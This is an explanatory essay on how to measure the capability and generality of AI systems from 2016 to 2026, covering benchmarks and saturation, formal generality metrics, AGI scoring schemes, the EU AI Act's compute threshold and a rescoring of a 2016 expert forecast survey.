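# Measuring how capable and how general AI has become over the past decade

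## The claim, and what a measurement of it would have to show

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of computing that builds systems for tasks that require intelligence when people do them, such as recognising objects, playing strategy games and answering questions. In 2016 the best-known AI systems each did one such task. By 2026 a single system could hold a conversation, write software and solve competition mathematics problems.

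Describing this change requires separating capability from generality, which people conflate in everyday speech. Capability is how hard the tasks are that a system can do. Generality is how evenly its successes are spread across different kinds of task, regardless of how capable it is at any one of them. The chess computer Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, was very capable at chess and not general at all. This distinction influenced the field's vocabulary. Goertzel, in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, recalls disliking the label "strong AI" for broad, human-like intelligence because its opposite, "weak AI", was an odd name for a program as strong at chess as Deep Blue. The inventor Ray Kurzweil was already using "narrow AI" for such programs, and Goertzel came to prefer "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) for the broad kind.

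### From Go programs to general-purpose models

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest professional Go players, four games to one. AlphaGo could only play Go. The image-recognition programs of those years were just as narrow. A program trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, could only label a picture from a fixed list.

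DQN, an earlier DeepMind program, came closer to generality. It learned to play Atari video games from the pixels on the screen, and Brundage (2015), in *Modeling Progress in AI*, thought the result impressive partly because nobody had to retune its settings for each game. The method was general, but DeepMind trained a new network for each game, and each network could play only that game. Brundage also reported a common view at the time that the sub-fields of AI were advancing rapidly while progress on systems that integrate them was more limited. Having one program that handles language well and another that handles vision well does not mean that anyone can build one program that does both.

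Language models learn from large bodies of text to predict what comes next. GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in 2019, continued whatever passage a user typed in and could also translate and summarise, though badly. GPT-3, from 2020, was more than a hundred times larger and could pick up many small tasks from a few examples in its input, with no further training. Progress after that was quick. Bengio (2025) wrote in *International AI Safety Report* that only a few years earlier, the best language models rarely produced a coherent paragraph.

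The next edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), covers evidence up to December 2025. It defines general-purpose AI as models and systems that perform a variety of tasks instead of specialising in one function or domain. By December 2025, the leading models scored over 90% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in subjects from chemistry to law. Models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI had solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. In 2019, AI systems could complete only software tasks that take a human expert a few seconds. By 2025, they could complete tasks that take an expert about 30 minutes, with an 80% success rate. GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 belong to the 2026 generation of frontier models, meaning the most capable models at a given date.

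### Several claims in one sentence

"AI has become more general" can be a claim about all AI systems or only some of them. As a claim about all systems, it is false, because many useful programs, such as those that screen card payments for fraud, remain as narrow as AlphaGo was. One could defend the claim by reserving the word "AI" for language models and calling everything narrower "statistics", but that chooses the definition to suit the conclusion. It is also a poor definition, since many of the narrow programs use the same deep learning methods at a smaller size. As a claim about some systems, it is true but weaker, and the old distinction between narrow and general AI remains in use because both kinds now exist.

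A claim about the average AI system would require a census of systems, which nobody has. It would also depend on how systems are counted. Suppose developers build a few dozen general-purpose models and, over the same years, a hundred thousand narrow ones. Average generality might barely change, or even fall, if every program counts equally, but it rises steeply if programs are weighted by use, since Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people use leading general-purpose systems each week. It is also unclear which systems count as general-purpose. The same report includes AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules, because researchers can adapt it to several tasks in biology, but another census might well classify it as narrow.

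The claim that can be tested is that the most general system of 2026 is more general than the most general system of 2016. A matching claim is that the most capable systems now do harder tasks. Neither claim depends on how many fraud detectors are running or implies anything about the typical program. But comparing only the top scores can mislead, because the best of a thousand noisy scores will usually beat the best of ten through luck alone, and far more models are now candidates for the top place.

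People often also claim, without marking it as a separate claim, that the change has a known speed. Supporting this takes much more than measurements at two points in time. In 2015 Brundage found that existing work on evaluating AI was static, in that it compared a given system with a benchmark without representing how the field had got there or where it might go. He also wanted measures that capture degrees of progress, unlike the Turing test, which a machine either passes or fails.

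### Order, equal intervals and a true zero

What we can conclude from a set of numbers depends on the kind of scale they form. The psychologist Stanley Smith Stevens published the best-known classification of scales in 1946, and three of his types matter here.

An ordinal scale gives only order. Finishing places in a race are ordinal, because they show that the second runner beat the third but not by how much. An interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, also has units of equal size. The step from 10 to 20 degrees equals the step from 20 to 30, and the two steps are also equal in Fahrenheit, at 18 degrees each. But 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 10, because zero is only the point at which water freezes. A ratio scale, such as length, adds a true zero, so a four-metre plank is twice as long as a two-metre plank whether they are measured in metres or feet.

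Ranking one system above another requires only a scale that puts systems in order. Saying that progress was faster in one period than in another requires a scale with equal intervals, because it compares two gains, and so does averaging scores across systems. Saying that one system is "twice as capable" as another requires a true zero, the point at which a system has no capability. A test score of zero does not establish that point, since a system that fails every question in a graduate physics exam may still be able to do arithmetic.

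If three successive models score 20, 40 and 60 on a test that can only rank them, the equal gaps don't show that capability rose by equal amounts. Squaring the scores or taking their logarithms would preserve the ranking but make the gaps unequal.

| Way of writing the same results | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Successive gains | Apparent trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 20 | 40 | 60 | 20, 20 | steady |
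| Score squared | 400 | 1,600 | 3,600 | 1,200, 2,000 | speeding up |
| Logarithm of score (base 2) | 4.3 | 5.3 | 5.9 | 1.0, 0.6 | slowing down |

A raw score is a ratio scale for the number of correct answers, but not necessarily for ability, because the test doesn't establish how much ability each extra correct answer represents. Some analysts hold that on every existing scale of AI capability, equal differences in score may not represent equal differences in capability. If they are right, we can still claim that the best systems have improved, but claims about how fast they improved need separate justification.

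### Benchmarks, saturation and construct validity

Most of the evidence comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. Benchmarks improve on anecdote because anyone can repeat them, but according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), researchers mostly report the result as if it were the capability itself. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, distinguish the phenomenon of interest from the task and the metric. In GSM8K, a well-known benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer word problems from school mathematics, and the metric is whether the answer matches exactly. A model's score describes its performance on that task under that metric, and using the score as evidence of mathematical reasoning requires a further argument.

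Benchmarks also wear out. Saturation is the point at which the best systems score so high that the benchmark no longer tells them apart. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, turn this into a number. They take the gap between the best score, s₁, and the fifth-best, s₅ (both as fractions), and divide it by the uncertainty one would expect from a test with n questions:

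R = (s₁ − s₅) / √[ (s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n ]

The saturation index is then exp(−R²), which approaches 1 as the gap shrinks relative to the noise. On a test of 10,000 questions, a best score of 92% and a fifth-best of 90% give an index of about 0.78, which the study classes as high saturation. If the fifth model had scored 80%, the index would be about 0.002.

Of the 60 language benchmarks in the study, 29 showed high or very high saturation. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, reports that this was true of 54.5% of benchmarks older than five years and 42.9% of those younger than two. The exact counts are less reliable than the general finding, because they depend on the formula's use of √n, a compromise that keeps very large tests from dominating. When Akhtar and colleagues used n instead, the benchmarks kept nearly the same ranking (a correlation of 0.92), but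 only 18.3% stayed in the same class, and most of the others moved to a neighbouring one. The index is therefore better at ranking benchmarks than at counting the saturated ones. It also measures how closely the top scores cluster, not how close they are to perfect, so a test on which every leading model is stuck at 30% can count as saturated.

The newest AI systems and older ones increasingly have scores on different tests, which makes it hard to compare systems across ten years. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found no MMLU score reported for GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5, although several frontier models had already passed 90 on it. A missing score does not prove that a test is saturated, since a developer may also drop a test to save money or to present a model favourably.

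Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. The AIME, an American mathematics competition that pupils take without calculators, shows how a test can lack it. Its problems use numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy. Bean and colleagues point out that language models struggle with large numbers, so a high AIME score would not predict performance on problems that contain them.

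Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmark papers from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. The reviewers found evidence for construct validity in 53.4% of the papers, a generous count because it includes papers whose authors only suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so in most of them a reader cannot tell whether a two-point lead could be due to chance. These percentages are approximate, since reviewers agreed only moderately on a sample of papers coded twice (0.52, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). The review also does not cover benchmarks from 2025 and 2026. Even so, a high score on one of the reviewed benchmarks needs supporting evidence before it counts as a measurement of reasoning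 or any similarly broad ability.

### Five questions for any figure

A competent sceptic can put the same questions to every number offered as proof that AI has become more capable or more general.

1. Which systems does it describe? GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a product that combines several models with web access and other software. The harness, meaning the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions during a test, can change the score, and so can the computing power and the amount of human tuning.
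2. Which tasks does it cover? In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, models answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in the United States correctly and 12% of those about Ethiopia. Whoever picks the questions has gone a long way towards picking the result.
3. Which scale is it on? A ranking can support "better". A claim about acceleration needs a reason to believe that the units are equal, and a claim about doubling needs a meaningful zero.
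4. Which choices did the analyst make after seeing the data? The saturation index depends on how many top models enter the comparison and how heavily the size of the test counts. Most figures involve several decisions of this kind, each defensible, and an analyst who already knows the outcomes can settle them in a convenient direction without meaning to.
5. What does it predict outside the test? Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the tendency of systems to do well in controlled tests and worse in real conditions. A figure earns more belief if it lets someone forecast a result that played no part in producing it, such as performance on a new benchmark or on a piece of paid work.

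## Putting a number on generality

Scoring a system's generality requires deciding which tasks to count, how much weight to give each one and how to combine the results. The best-known definitions differ widely in these choices. Most also mix generality with capability, so a system can raise its score by doing harder tasks, even if its successes are not spread more evenly across tasks.

### Every task a computer can simulate

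Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who both later worked at Google DeepMind, avoided picking tasks by including all of them. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they describe intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and they write it as a sum over environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) · V(π, ν)

The agent π is a rule that picks each action based on everything that has happened so far. An environment ν is anything, such as a maze or a card game, that responds to actions with observations and rewards and that a computer program can simulate. V(π, ν) is the reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment, with later rewards discounted, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(ν) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it.

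The term 2^(−K(ν)) is the weight, so an environment whose shortest program has 10 bits gets a weight of 1/1,024, and each further bit halves it. Legg and Hutter defend this preference for simple environments with Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations are preferable. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects that defence. Occam's razor is usually advice about what to believe, and using it to justify counting success in simple environments more heavily requires a further argument.

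Nobody can calculate the sum, because no algorithm finds K for every environment and nobody can run an agent in infinitely many of them. Any actual score is therefore an approximation based on a sample of environments. Better approximation would not fix a second problem, which is that the length of a program depends on the language it is written in, or technically on the reference machine (the universal Turing machine that runs it). Changing the machine provably changes K by no more than a constant, but K is in the exponent of each environment's weight, so a difference of 20 bits changes the weight by a factor of about a million.

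The choice of machine can reverse the ranking of two agents. Suppose agent X earns 0.9 in a maze and 0.2 in a card game, while agent Y earns 0.3 and 0.8. On a machine where the maze takes 2 bits and the card game takes 5, X scores 0.23 and Y scores 0.10. On a machine where the maze takes 5 bits and the card game takes 2, X scores 0.08 and Y scores 0.21.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that such reversals can be almost total. They take any agent that a program can imitate, however foolish, and define an environment that behaves normally as long as an agent acts exactly as the chosen one would, but gives zero reward forever after the first departure. They then choose weights under which this environment dominates the sum. Under these weights, the chosen agent scores arbitrarily close to the maximum, while AIXI, the theoretical agent that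 is optimal under the original weights, scores arbitrarily close to the minimum. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

A machine built to punish disobedience seems an unreasonable choice for counting program lengths, but ruling it out requires a way to tell natural machines from contrived ones. Leike and Hutter report that the search for a natural machine has not succeeded. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) therefore makes the weights an explicit input to the measure, so anyone who ranks two systems this way has to state the weights along with the ranking.

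In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) offer a related but more practical measure, defining generality as a model's expected performance on a task drawn at random from some distribution. This doesn't require program lengths, but the evaluator has to choose the distribution, and a different mixture of tasks gives a different score. They also point out that the average hides important differences, since two systems can have the same average when one fails only on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest.

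### Success plotted against difficulty

Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, keep the two properties apart. They arrange tasks by difficulty, h, and record the share of tasks that a system solves at each level, ψ(h). Four formulas follow, with the integrals running over all difficulties:

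- Capability: Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh, the area under the curve
- Moment: M = ∫ h · ψ(h) dh, which grows when successes lie at higher difficulties
- Spread: S = √(2M − Ψ²)
- Generality: Γ = 1/S

The spread is zero for a system that solves everything up to some level and nothing beyond it. Moving any success from an easy task to a harder one, with the total unchanged, increases the spread and lowers generality. A normalised version runs from −1 to +1. Here are three imaginary systems on a scale of difficulty from 0 to 10:

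| System | What it solves | Capability | Spread | Generality | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | everything up to 5, nothing above | 5 | 0 | infinite | +1 |
| Q | half the tasks at every difficulty | 5 | 5 | 0.20 | 0 |
| R | nothing below 5, everything above | 5 | 7.07 | 0.14 | −1 |

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues show that measuring generality by how much a system's scores vary between subjects is unreliable, because the result depends on how the tasks are grouped. In their example, two agents each solve 62.5% of the same 24 items. When the items are grouped into six tasks, the first agent's scores have a variance of 0.016 and the second's 0.203, so the first looks more general. But when the items are grouped into four subject areas, the first agent fails every item in one of them. The second agent consistently solves the easy items and solves fewer as they get harder.

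They applied the measures to people, animals and programs. On a maze puzzle, 496 people had a mean normalised generality of 0.31, and 13% scored below zero, meaning they did worse on the easy mazes than on the hard ones. Capability and generality were almost unrelated on this puzzle (correlation 0.03). On letter series, where the task is to fill in or continue a sequence, 48 people averaged 0.45. Two programs built around regular steps through the alphabet were highly capable but less general than most of the people, because they solved some hard series of that type and missed simple series of other types. Ten rats, which had to tell a new odour from up to 72 earlier ones, had low generality because their success hardly depended on how many odours they had to remember.

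In object recognition, humans scored higher than macaques and six neural networks on both capability and generality. That result is weaker than it looks because the images covered a narrow range of difficulty and the setup may have linked the two measures. On simple trial-and-error learning tasks, however, learning programs were about as capable as humans and more general.

Each of these experiments covered one kind of task. Generality over letter series is much narrower than generality over law, music and plumbing, so the results show that the two properties can vary separately but don't rank humans and machines on breadth. The curve is also an average, so it doesn't show which tasks a system solves. System Q in the table could be a specialist that solves every task in one subject and none in another, or an unreliable generalist that succeeds half the time at everything.

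The scale of difficulty is the most important input. For the letter series, it came from a mathematical measure of how much computation each series requires, which doesn't depend on test-takers' results. Often there is no such measure, or there are several. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also scored 419 programs that sort iris flowers into species, using two reasonable definitions of a hard flower. Under one definition, the most general program was a type of decision tree and the most capable was a neural network. Under the other, the most general was a support vector machine and the most capable was a linear discriminant.

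The formula has also changed. Dhar and colleagues say that they follow the 2021 measure, but they compute the spread as the dispersion of successes around the average difficulty of the tasks solved. A specialist that solves only the tasks between difficulty 9 and 10 has a generality of 0.24 under the original formula, far below system P. Under the later formula, the specialist scores 3.5 and system P only 0.31, because that formula measures how tightly successes cluster and ignores whether they cluster at the easy end. Anyone quoting a generality score of this type should say which formula produced it.

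### Learning a skill and having one

AlphaGo's skill at Go came from its developers' choice of method and from an enormous number of games. François Chollet, the researcher behind the ARC puzzle benchmarks, argued in 2019 that a developer can buy skill at any known task in this way, with built-in knowledge or with more training data. He therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills over a stated range of tasks. In simplified form, each task contributes:

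skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Priors are the relevant information a system has before it starts a task, and experience is the relevant new information it takes in while learning. Generalisation difficulty measures, from 0 to 1, how far the final test departs from what the training would prepare a system for. The score averages these contributions over the whole range of tasks, weighting each task by how much the evaluator values it.

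Suppose two systems both reach a skill of 0.9 on an unfamiliar puzzle with a generalisation difficulty of 0.5, so an ordinary benchmark would give them the same score. The first began with priors of 0.1 and needed 0.2 of experience, which gives 1.5. The second began with priors of 0.4 and needed 0.4 of experience, which gives about 0.56.

Like the universal measure, the full formula depends on the lengths of shortest programs, so nobody can calculate it for a real system. Nobody knows, also, how much of a language model's web training text is relevant to a given puzzle. ARC, whose latest version is ARC-AGI-3, approximates the idea with puzzles that require only elementary notions of objects, goals, counting and geometry. Success on puzzles the system has not seen is a proxy for efficiency, but only if developers do not train on many similar puzzles.

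How far such a score carries over to other tasks has to be tested. Dhar and colleagues compared scores on two versions of ARC with standings on LMArena, a site where people vote for the answer they prefer, and found that the model with the higher ARC score was not necessarily the one people preferred. This is weak evidence against Chollet's definition, which does not concern people's preferences, but it does count against using an ARC score as an overall grade.

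Chollet deliberately limits his range of tasks to human ones. He compares the mind to the body, which can run, climb and swim but would not survive in most of the universe, and he sees no reason to expect any intelligence to be absolutely general. On this view, the absolute generality Legg and Hutter were looking for may not exist, and the honest approach is to name a range of tasks and measure generality within it.

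### Ability domains from human psychology

Psychologists have been classifying mental abilities for over a century. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They draw ten domains of ability from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the model behind most modern intelligence tests, and assign 10 points to each.

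| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

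Hendrycks and colleagues specify many small tasks with examples, and people use the best tests available at the time to judge whether a system can do them. The definition can therefore remain useful after any one benchmark becomes outdated, but two testers could give the same system different total scores. The definition also excludes physical skills and is not meant to predict how much paid work a system could do.

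GPT-5 clearly scores higher than GPT-4, but whether its scores are more even depends on how one measures evenness. The standard deviation across the ten domains rose from 2.7 points for GPT-4 to 3.1 for GPT-5, so GPT-5's scores are less even in absolute terms. As a share of the average score, the standard deviation fell from 99% to 55%. The number of domains with no points at all fell from four to one. The last two figures could be used to argue that generality is growing, and the first to question it, though all three come from the same table.

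### The choice of mean

The total in that table is an arithmetic mean, so a strong domain makes up for a weak one. For example, a system that scores 0.9 on three domains and 0.1 on the other two has the same total as a system that scores 0.58 on all five.

| Way of combining the five scores | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Geometric mean | 0.37 | 0.58 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.21 | 0.58 |
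| Lowest score | 0.1 | 0.58 |
| Domains at 0.6 or above | 3 | 0 |

A is as general as B by the arithmetic mean. It is much less general by the geometric and harmonic means, but far more general by the number of domains in which it scores above a pass mark of 0.6.

If the scores are probabilities of success, one can defend a choice of mean by stating what the system is for. The arithmetic mean is the chance of success on one task from a randomly chosen domain, and by this measure A and B are equal. The geometric mean is relevant when a job needs all five abilities in turn and one failure ruins it. If successes are independent, A completes such a job 0.7% of the time and B 6.6%, about nine times as often. The harmonic mean fits a system that can retry until it succeeds. A would need an average of 4.7 attempts per task and B 1.7.

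None of these means measures evenness alone. A system C that scores 0.1 in every domain is perfectly even, but every mean in the table is lower for C than for A. The ratio of the geometric mean to the arithmetic mean comes closer to measuring only evenness. It is 0.64 for A and 1 for both B and C.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to the arithmetic mean in the score that Hendrycks and colleagues use, on the ground that a system could look general while failing completely at memory or reasoning. He replaces it with a family of means:

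AGI_p = [ (1/n) · Σ sᵢ^p ]^(1/p)

Here sᵢ is the score in domain i and n the number of domains. Setting p to 1 gives the arithmetic mean and setting it to −1 the harmonic mean. The geometric mean is the limit as p approaches 0, and as p falls further the result approaches the lowest single score. Fourati averages the result over all values of p from −1 to 1. GPT-4 then drops from 27% to 7%, and GPT-5 from 58% to 24%. (The 58% is one point above the total that Hendrycks and colleagues now give.)

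The objection is sound, but a single zero makes the geometric mean zero, whatever the other scores are. Fourati therefore replaces each zero with a millionth, and the 16% he reports as GPT-5's geometric mean depends on that choice. With a thousandth instead, it would be about 31%. A geometric mean also requires zero to mean a complete lack of the ability, but a system could score zero on a set of memory tests and still have some memory.

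How the domains are divided affects the score even more. Three of the ten domains cover memory. Merging them into one and weighting the resulting eight domains equally raises GPT-5's arithmetic mean from 57% to 65%. Its geometric mean rises from zero, or roughly 15% with Fourati's floor, to 58%, because the zero for storage is averaged with the scores for working memory and retrieval. Fourati also applies the geometric mean at a finer level, to the subskills within each domain. GPT-5's auditory score then falls from about 60% to near zero, because the model recognises speech but scores zero on rhythm. Almost any person would also get a zero if skills were divided finely enough.

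Fourati supports the stricter score by noting that GPT-5's 24% is closer than 58% to its results on ARC-AGI-2, which were 10% or 18% depending on the version of the model. The comparison proves little because the score and the ARC-AGI-2 results are on different scales, and a harder or easier set of puzzles would have changed the ARC-AGI-2 results without any change in the model.

### Profiles, and what unevenness counts against

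*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, proposes replacing the single number with a profile of ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation of outputs, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, each combine several of these. The framework measures speed separately from the faculties, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues treat it as a full domain.

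Under the protocol, evaluators first test the system on tasks that developers have not seen and that an independent party has checked. They then give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Finally, they report the percentage of these people that the system outperforms in each faculty.

So far the framework is only a plan. The published profiles describe hypothetical systems, and Burnell and colleagues say that good tests are scarce for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Percentiles show rank but not the size of the differences in ability. They also depend on who is in the human sample, and they can't show further progress once a system beats everyone in it. Scores also depend on the tools built into a system, because the framework tests whole systems. Burnell and colleagues admit that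 this resembles crediting a person with more intelligence for owning a calculator, and they ask that human participants get the same tools.

A profile also makes it easy to set too high a standard without noticing. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand would beat the median person on all of them. Human abilities tend to go together, as do AI models' benchmark scores, so the actual share is higher, but still a minority. An uneven profile alone does not distinguish an AI system from a person.

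A different kind of unevenness puzzles users of language models. A model may give expert-level answers in a law exam and then lose at tic-tac-toe, a game in which a careful child can always force a draw. One view is that the model is less general than its exam results suggest, and another is that it is only unlike us, since "easy" here means easy for people. People also look uneven when difficulty is measured by something other than human experience. They easily find a nearly shortest route through a handful of points, but do worse than a very simple rule when asked for the longest route.

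The disagreement is about what the scale of difficulty should be based on. If it is based on human error rates, part of what looks like low generality is only a difference between which tasks are hard for AI and which are hard for people. If it is based on the computation a task requires, failing an easy task counts against generality for any kind of mind. Tic-tac-toe has fewer than 6,000 possible positions and a short program plays it perfectly, so losing at it counts on either scale. Spelling mistakes are a less clear case. Burnell and colleagues link language models' trouble with spelling to the fact that the models take in text as tokens, which are often chunks of several letters. The mistakes still count if spelling was on the list of tasks, but they are weak evidence of how the model will do on other easy tasks.

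### A legal test for generality

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, so it had to define those models before researchers had agreed on how to measure generality. The Act defines them as models that display "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, but it gives no formula for either criterion.

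In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission uses training compute and type of output as a proxy for generality. It treats a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and if it can generate language, or produce images or video from text. The Commission calls this criterion indicative. A model trained with ten times that much compute only to transcribe speech is not considered general-purpose, because it does a narrow set of tasks. A model below the threshold can still qualify if it turns out to be general.

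A threshold based on training computation is useful to regulators because developers can estimate the amount in advance, without running many tests or arguing about how to average the scores. But training computation is a poor measure of generality, since it measures the resources used to make a model rather than the model's abilities. Better training methods also let developers reach the same abilities with less computation, so a fixed threshold will miss more and more models that are as general as those it once covered.

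## Choosing tasks on which systems ten years apart can be compared

AlphaGo, the 2016 Go program, cannot take a test written for a language model because it accepts only Go board positions as input. Making the test easier does not solve the problem, because every frontier model of 2026 would get close to full marks on a test easy enough to show what GPT-2 could do in 2019. Such a test would not measure how far ahead of GPT-2 the newer models are.

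The best-known continuous series start too late to cover the decade. METR, which tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. This series goes back only to GPT-2. The research institute Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which goes back only to the early 2020s. Neither series includes AlphaGo or the image-recognition programs of 2016. The early part of METR's series is also less reliable than the rest. One researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) called the figures from before 2024 "flaky", because it is hard to time people accurately on very short tasks.

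To compare current AI systems with those from 2016, an analyst can link two tests using systems scored on both, count the tasks that a single system can do, or score systems on a list of tasks written in advance.

### Linking tests through systems that took both

Linking works best in chess. Programs get a rating by playing opponents who already have one, so new programs are placed on the same scale as old ones. In a 1995 textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs from 1965 onwards (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020, *Forecasting AI Progress*). By extending the line, they correctly predicted that a program would overtake Garry Kasparov, then the world champion, in 1997.

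The rules of chess stayed the same over those decades, but AI benchmarks keep changing, so an analyst has to work out how a score on one test translates into a score on the next. Suppose models V, W, X and Y appear a year apart. V, W and X score 40%, 70% and 90% on an old test, and W, X and Y score 10%, 30% and 70% on a harder one. W and X are 20 percentage points apart on both tests, so one analyst treats a point on either test as worth the same. Another analyst prefers log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, because going from 90% to 95% halves the errors and arguably deserves more credit than going from 50% to 55%. The gap between W and X in log-odds is also the same on both tests, at 1.35.

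| Method of linking | V to W | W to X | X to Y | Apparent trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 30 | 20 | 40 | slows down, then doubles its pace |
| Log-odds | 1.25 | 1.35 | 1.69 | speeds up at every step |

Both methods fit the shared systems perfectly, so the data cannot show which one is right.

School testing agencies also face this problem when they follow pupils from one year to the next. They have to put tests of increasing difficulty on one scale, usually by giving some of the same questions to neighbouring year groups. The same pupils can seem to learn faster or more slowly as they get older, depending on how the agency links the tests.

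AI researchers have less data for linking tests than the testing agencies do. Thousands of pupils may link one school test to the next, while two benchmarks may have only a handful of models in common. Developers can also train a model on questions like those in one of the tests. If W's developer had done this with the old test, the drop in W's score on the new one would be exaggerated, making the new test look harder than it is and giving every later model too much credit.

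Gruetzemacher and colleagues go further and say that the methods of psychometrics, the science of mental testing, do not apply to measuring progress in AI. They give no argument for this, and Epoch AI has since used one of those methods to build the ECI. The objection therefore works better against particular links than against linking in general.

Even a good method needs systems that have been run on both tests, and AlphaGo cannot be run on a language test. A language model can play Go or chess, which would put it on the same rating scale as the older programs, but that scale measures only skill at one game, not what else the newer system can do.

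### Counting the tasks one system can do

The claim about generality concerns single systems, so the most direct approach is to count the tasks one system can do without modification. AlphaGo can do one, as can each of DQN's Atari networks. GPT-3 can do more because it could switch between tasks, and a frontier model of 2026 can do more still.

The number of tasks a model can do depends on how tasks are divided, and there is no natural way to divide them. Translation could be one task, or one for each combination of source and target language. A model that translates between any two of 100 languages would then do either one task or 9,900. Two analysts could agree on everything the model can do and still report totals that differ by a factor of thousands.

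The word "unmodified" also needs a rule. A 2026 model working in a harness can write and run programs. If it writes a Go program that wins, one analyst may say that the model can play Go, and another that it can only write software. A strict rule would fix the trained model and the harness and let only the written instructions change between tasks. AlphaGo scores one under any of these rules, so the choice of rule affects the size of the change but not its direction. Anyone who reports a count therefore has to publish the rules used.

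### A task list from 2016

Using a list of tasks fixed in advance prevents evaluators from choosing tasks after seeing what systems can do. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, and her colleagues asked machine-learning researchers when AI would be able to do each of 32 tasks. They asked a few dozen researchers about each task, all of whom had published at one of two leading conferences. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system for it within a year, even if none chose to. Grace and her colleagues could not have picked the tasks to suit today's language models, because even GPT-2 came out three years later.

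Levermore (2023), writing for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, judged that AI systems could do 10 of the 32 tasks by February 2023. He gave a 90% chance that the true number was between 7 and 15.

| Kind of task | On the list | Met by February 2023 | Which ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech and translation | 6 | 1 | transcribing speech |
| Questions, writing and music | 7 | 3 | factual, open-ended and unsettled questions |
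| Images and video | 3 | 2 | grouping unfamiliar objects, showing a scene from a new angle |
| Mathematics, code and physics | 5 | 2 | sorting long lists, simple Python programs |
| Games | 8 | 2 | poker, explaining moves |
| Robotics | 3 | 0 | none |

Levermore estimated from the researchers' median forecasts that they had expected about nine tasks to be feasible by then. The actual total was close to that, but AI had advanced faster than forecast in text and coding, and more slowly in game playing and robotics.

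Levermore made these judgments alone in a quickly written blog post, *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 expert survey on progress in AI*, and calls them somewhat subjective. Readders on the Effective Altruism Forum, where the post appeared, disputed several of them, and he changed two. He had counted the video game StarCraft II as met, but withdrew it because DeepMind's AlphaStar beat 99.8% of human players without consistently beating the very best. He then counted the task of explaining moves in games as met, which kept the total at ten.

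The evidence for that second change was weak. Levermore had played Scrabble with ChatGPT, which explained its own moves well. He had also asked it to imagine watching an Atari program and to describe what the program was doing. The 2016 task was to explain a machine's moves in any game that machines play well. A plausible account of imaginary moves doesn't show that ChatGPT could do this.

The claim about sorting is also doubtful. The task was for a system to learn to sort lists much longer than any in its training, without being told what form the solution takes. Levermore's evidence was an algorithm that sorted up to a billion numbers, on average 3.4 times as fast as the standard routine in the programming language C++, but its speed doesn't show that a system learned to do this.

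The dispute over the Python task was about the word "given". The system had to write a sorting program "given only" a definition of a sorted list and some examples. OpenAI had trained Codex, its code-writing model, on public code that included many such programs. Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Impacts initially thought this disqualified Codex. Levermore read the condition as covering only what the system receives when someone sets it the task.

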